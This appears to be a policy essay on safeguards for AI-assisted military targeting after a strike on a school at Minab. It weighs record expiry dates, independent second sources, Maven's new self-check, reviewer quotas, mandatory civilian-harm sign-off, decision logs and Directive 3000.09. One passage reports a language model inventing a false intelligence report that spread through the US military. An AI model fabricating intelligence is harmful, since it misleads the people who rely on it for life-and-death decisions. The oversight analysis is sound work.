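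### Expiry dates on intelligence records

An expiry date on building records guards against changes in use that no one notices. If 1% of buildings change use each year, about 96 of every 1,000 records would be wrong after ten years, compared with two or three after 90 days.

The database can show a warning when a record passes its date, or it can take the target off the strike list until an analyst rechecks it. Before the attack on Iran it only gave warnings, which according to Aydogan were part of the platform staff use to develop targets.

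Summaries of CNN's report differ on what the warnings required. Harici says a senior officer had to approve any target before it was added to the list. A Bulgarian account, Actualno's *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, says the warnings themselves required this approval. If the Bulgarian version is right, the military already had a sensible rule that sent doubtful records to someone senior, but it failed because the senior officers were also in a hurry.

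Removing expired targets from the list takes more time than a warning does. If 300 of 1,000 records had expired and checking each against a recent image took 15 minutes, the checks would take 75 hours, or about one ten-hour day for eight analysts. With records as old as those CNN's sources described, the rule might have held back much of the list, and commanders would have looked for a way around it.

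An expiry date on target records could fail in several ways. American commands set many of their own age limits, so a commander could lengthen one. Staff could renew records in bulk. Software can renew a record by accident when it attaches a new photograph to an old entry. The expiry date should therefore apply to the building's function, which is what makes it a target, and only evidence about that function should reset the date.

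Some waivers of the image check will be necessary, for instance when cloud hides a site. An officer outside the command could grant them one target at a time, with a written reason. Getting a waiver has to take longer than checking the image, because if writing the reason takes two minutes and the check takes 15, hurried staff will request waivers instead.

### A second check from an independent source

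Reviewers can all make the same mistake if they trust one faulty record. To guard against this, the person checking needs a second source that did not come from that record, such as a new image, a local map or a call to someone who knows the town.

The kind of error determines how different the second source must be. Wood and Rebera imagine software that marks an unarmed person as a threat. Someone watching the same footage sees that the person has no weapon and catches the mistake. A second look at the same data is enough because the software misread the footage. A second look would not have helped a reviewer at Minab whose only data was a mislabeled database entry.

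Two organisations may rely on the same source. According to a press report cited by Human Rights Watch, officers at Central Command created the coordinates for the Minab strike from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. That agency is also one of the four that normally vet targets under the published American procedure, so if it voted on this target, it was checking its own data.

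The false report about a Chinese ship carrying nuclear parts in spring 2026 shows a similar danger. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) says the report circulated across the US military and immediately caused alarm. Each office that passed it on could have made it look better supported without adding any evidence. Only a search for separate corroboration revealed that a language model had invented the information.

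A staff short of time could start with targets whose military status depends on a single source. If there were 200 of those, ten people spending half an hour on each target could check them all in a day. For a fleeting target, there may be time only for a look through a drone's camera.

An order can be enough to set aside a rule requiring supporting evidence, as when Israel reportedly halved the evidence it required to support a Lavender prediction. A commander can also get around the rule without changing it, by counting a second report as support when it merely repeats the first. Asking staff to record where each source got its information would make that harder to do unnoticed.

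### Can Maven check its own inputs?

After the Minab strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind proposed targets. The Los Angeles Times reports that, according to a person familiar with the matter, the feature looks for "factors that would disqualify a target" and flags errors that human reviewers may have missed. The person said it had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but the account gives no figures for false alarms or for wrong targets the feature overlooked. It is also unclear whether a flag blocks a strike or only appears on a screen, where a commander could ignore it as easily as the older warnings.

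Software's independence as a check depends more on its data than on who wrote it. Software can find a conflict between two databases in seconds, but only if it has access to both. Giving the existing software new satellite images or a public map of schools could change the result far more than rerunning the check on the same data with a different language model.

In a hypothetical list of 1,000 targets, ten are wrong. The software flags eight of them and 5% of the correct ones, so analysts have about 58 targets to examine. At 15 minutes each, that takes under 15 hours, compared with 250 for the whole list. But staff who treat the lack of a flag as approval will let the other two wrong targets through, and they are more likely to do so if the feature usually works. Some personnel at Central Command reportedly trusted Maven in this way before the feature existed.

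A more ambitious proposal in War on the Rocks is to use AI as a "live red team" that argues against each recommended target on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. The article also suggests using AI to find relevant precedents and warn of objections from allies. It acknowledges that this would require more trust in the technology than governments now have, and it reports no trial of the idea.

Wood and Rebera accept that a machine that does not tire may be the right supervisor in some cases, but they argue that people respond to features of a situation that nobody can write down as rules. This is a good objection to letting software judge whether a lawful strike is wise. It applies less to Minab, where it might have been enough to follow a fairly simple rule of comparing the old picture with a new one and reporting any new walls or playgrounds.

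### A limit on targets per reviewer

A daily quota for each reviewer protects the time available for each target. Once reviewers reach it, the remaining targets wait for someone else or for the next day. At 20 minutes a target, one person can review 30 in a ten-hour shift. Checking a list of 1,000 would take ten reviewers more than three days, or 34 reviewers one day. Commanders could still choose a long list, but they would first have to find enough reviewers.

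The evidence for quotas is indirect. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems used against Iran largely did what their programmers intended, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Wood and Rebera's idea that judgment is a resource that can run short also supports a limit, although they do not propose a number. A quota that suits tanks in an open field would be far too high for men in apartment blocks.

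A commander under pressure could get around the quota by appointing clerks as reviewers or counting a compound of twelve buildings as one target. Staff might also approve all 30 targets in the first hour and spend the rest of the shift on other work, in which case the quota would limit output without making anyone more careful. The quota also would not help if the record were faulty.

### A civilian-harm check that a local commander cannot waive

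Before the attack on Iran, consulting the civilian-harm specialists was routine but optional. A stricter rule would keep a target off the final list until a specialist had signed off on it, and only an official outside the operational command could waive that requirement.

The specialists need not always oppose a strike. Michigan Public reports that they have also suggested precision munitions or smaller weapons, which may let an attack go ahead on schedule with less harm. To save time, software could first compare the target list with a map of schools, clinics and homes, and the specialists could review only the targets close to them. If that left 200 of 1,000 targets and each took one person half an hour, a team of ten could finish in a ten-hour day. The software would have flagged the Minab school if it was on the map, because it stood less than 100 yards from the naval installation, according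 to Military Times.

The case for this safeguard is plausible but unproven, and its weak point is above the local commander. The Pentagon's leadership cut the teams in 2025 despite a federal law on civilian protection. Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, told Michigan Public that the department had given civilian protection a lower priority "at every level". If she is right, moving the waiver from Central Command to Washington would mostly just change who signs it.

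Making the signature compulsory would at least change the incentive to cut the review team. Cutting the team speeds up a campaign when review is optional, but slows it down if no target can proceed without a signature. A defence secretary who wants speed would then have a reason to hire specialists. This works only if Congress writes the rule into law, because the department can rewrite its own instructions.

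### Logs of what the reviewer saw

A log would record which images and reports a reviewer opened and for how long, what the software recommended, and what the reviewer decided. Recording this automatically takes almost none of the reviewer's time, but somebody has to read the logs later. That would be too late to stop a strike that day, but the reader could find that someone approved 400 targets at 12 seconds each, or that a staff rejected none of the last thousand.

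War on the Rocks points to the inquiry into the 2021 Kabul strike, which reconstructed what the analysts saw and assumed. Investigators cannot learn as much when software proposes a target and nobody can trace how it did so. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the congressional hearing in September 2026 that a small change in the input can make statistical AI produce a very different output. The log therefore has to keep the exact data and software version from the day of the decision.

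The Pentagon already requires similar records from its programmers. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026. It treats code written by AI as "unverified input" and requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that affect security or safety. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. Although the instruction doesn't cover targeting, it is hard to argue that such records are impractical there when the same department requires them for code.

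Commanders could switch off the logging when they are in a hurry, or restrict access to the results if they are embarrassed by them. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command "locked down" the interviews from the Minab inquiry so that only a handful of officers could see them, even though the interviews might have helped commanders who were still striking Iran. Cohen also reports that the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency lost his job after an agency assessment contradicted President Trump's claims about earlier strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. Analysts who remember that may be reluctant to report what the logs contain. Automatically sending a copy of the logs to the inspector general would make them harder to hide.

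Logged time is also only a clue. A file can stay open while its reviewer fetches coffee.

### Training and rehearsal

Training could correct false beliefs about what software does. If staff at Central Command thought Maven would warn them about old intelligence, one sentence in a briefing could have corrected them. Chapa called for specialised AI training for people who work with targeting and intelligence systems. Nadibaidze and colleagues recommend practical guidance and training to help users question what algorithms produce.

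The West Point cadets' resistance to bad advice is encouraging, although the experiment could not show that training caused it. Instructors could get more direct evidence from an exercise in which they hide 20 wrong targets in a list of 200 and count how many a team catches in an hour and in a day. They should include some errors that the team can find only by calling another office, to see whether anyone calls. Anna Mysyshyn told the hearing that tests should include realistic time pressure and show whether operators can interrupt a system.

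Training reviewers takes a day or two before a war instead of hours during one, so it is among the easier safeguards to adopt. It is also easy to undo, because a command that needs more reviewers can assign untrained people, and frequent software updates can make last year's course misleading.

### How far does Directive 3000.09 reach?

The Pentagon's main rule on human control of AI in combat, Directive 3000.09 of 2023, covers weapons. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A Tomahawk flying to coordinates that a person chose appears to comply, even if that person relied on a ten-year-old record.

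The directive arguably applies to Maven. The directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons mentions functions such as alerting operators to potential targets and prioritizing selected targets, and Maven does both. General Donahue agreed that Maven was a weapons system. But the definition describes functions of a weapon, and software that combines intelligence for many units does not clearly fit it. The argument for applying the directive is strongest where one program handles a target from detection until it reaches the crew that fires.

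Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions and calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap. Clearer wording would help classify borderline systems, but it would do little for a target list that a person formally approves unless the directive also covered the software that produces the list.

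Even then, the word "appropriate" sets no minimum review time and requires no second source. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has exercised some judgment, and under the directive, the department decides whether it was enough.

### International commitments and Congress

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an American initiative, covers military AI capabilities in general, including decision support. States that endorse it agree that people who use or approve these systems should have enough training to understand the systems' limits and reduce automation bias, and that the states' own defence personnel should be able to audit the systems. However, the declaration is not legally binding and provides for no inspectors, so a state that endorses it could still cut its checks as soon as a war begins.

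At the United Nations, decision support fits better in the General Assembly's separate discussion of military AI than in the long-running talks on autonomous weapons. A resolution of December 2024 affirmed that international law applies to military uses of AI, and another a year later provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. These exchanges can spread good practice but cannot oblige anyone to check a target. Nadibaidze and colleagues want international work to go further, through binding rules, standards developed from practice, or both. The European Union's AI Act is binding but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

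Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, a witness at the September 2026 hearing, suggested that the Pentagon disclose information about AI's part in targeting in its annual report on civilian casualties. Section 1057 of the National Defense Authorization Act requires that report but, as Military Times explains, does not specifically require the Pentagon to identify whether AI contributed to an incident. Klasing's recommendation had no legal force at the time of the hearing.

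The change would help researchers compare strikes made with and without AI. It would not delay any strike, but its value would depend on the logs being kept honestly. Steven Feldstein goes a little further, suggesting that the Pentagon review operations afterwards to check whether AI-assisted systems accurately identified the intended targets. Both measures could make the next campaign safer, but only if the findings reach the people planning it.

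### What suppliers' terms leave out

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over two limits on the use of Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February statement that the company would not support mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the model for any lawful purpose and, when Anthropic refused, moved to exclude the company as a supply-chain risk.

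Neither limit covered human review of target lists. If Claude ranks a thousand buildings and an officer approves each one, the weapons are not fully autonomous, however briefly the officer looks. The Pentagon could have accepted both of Anthropic's conditions and still used the model in the way described for the opening strikes on Iran. The dispute mattered, but its outcome would not have determined how carefully anyone checked the school at Minab.

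A supplier could write stricter terms, for example by requiring a second source for every target. It would struggle to enforce them, because it would need classified records to check whether an officer had consulted the source. Customers may also misunderstand the existing terms, as users of tools such as Maven reportedly often do.

Suppliers have more influence through the design of their software. Palantir could make Maven show the age and origin of a building's classification beside the button that approves the strike, and disable the button when the classification has expired. The military could order the restriction removed or buy from a competitor, but someone would have to request either change, probably in writing and before the next crisis.
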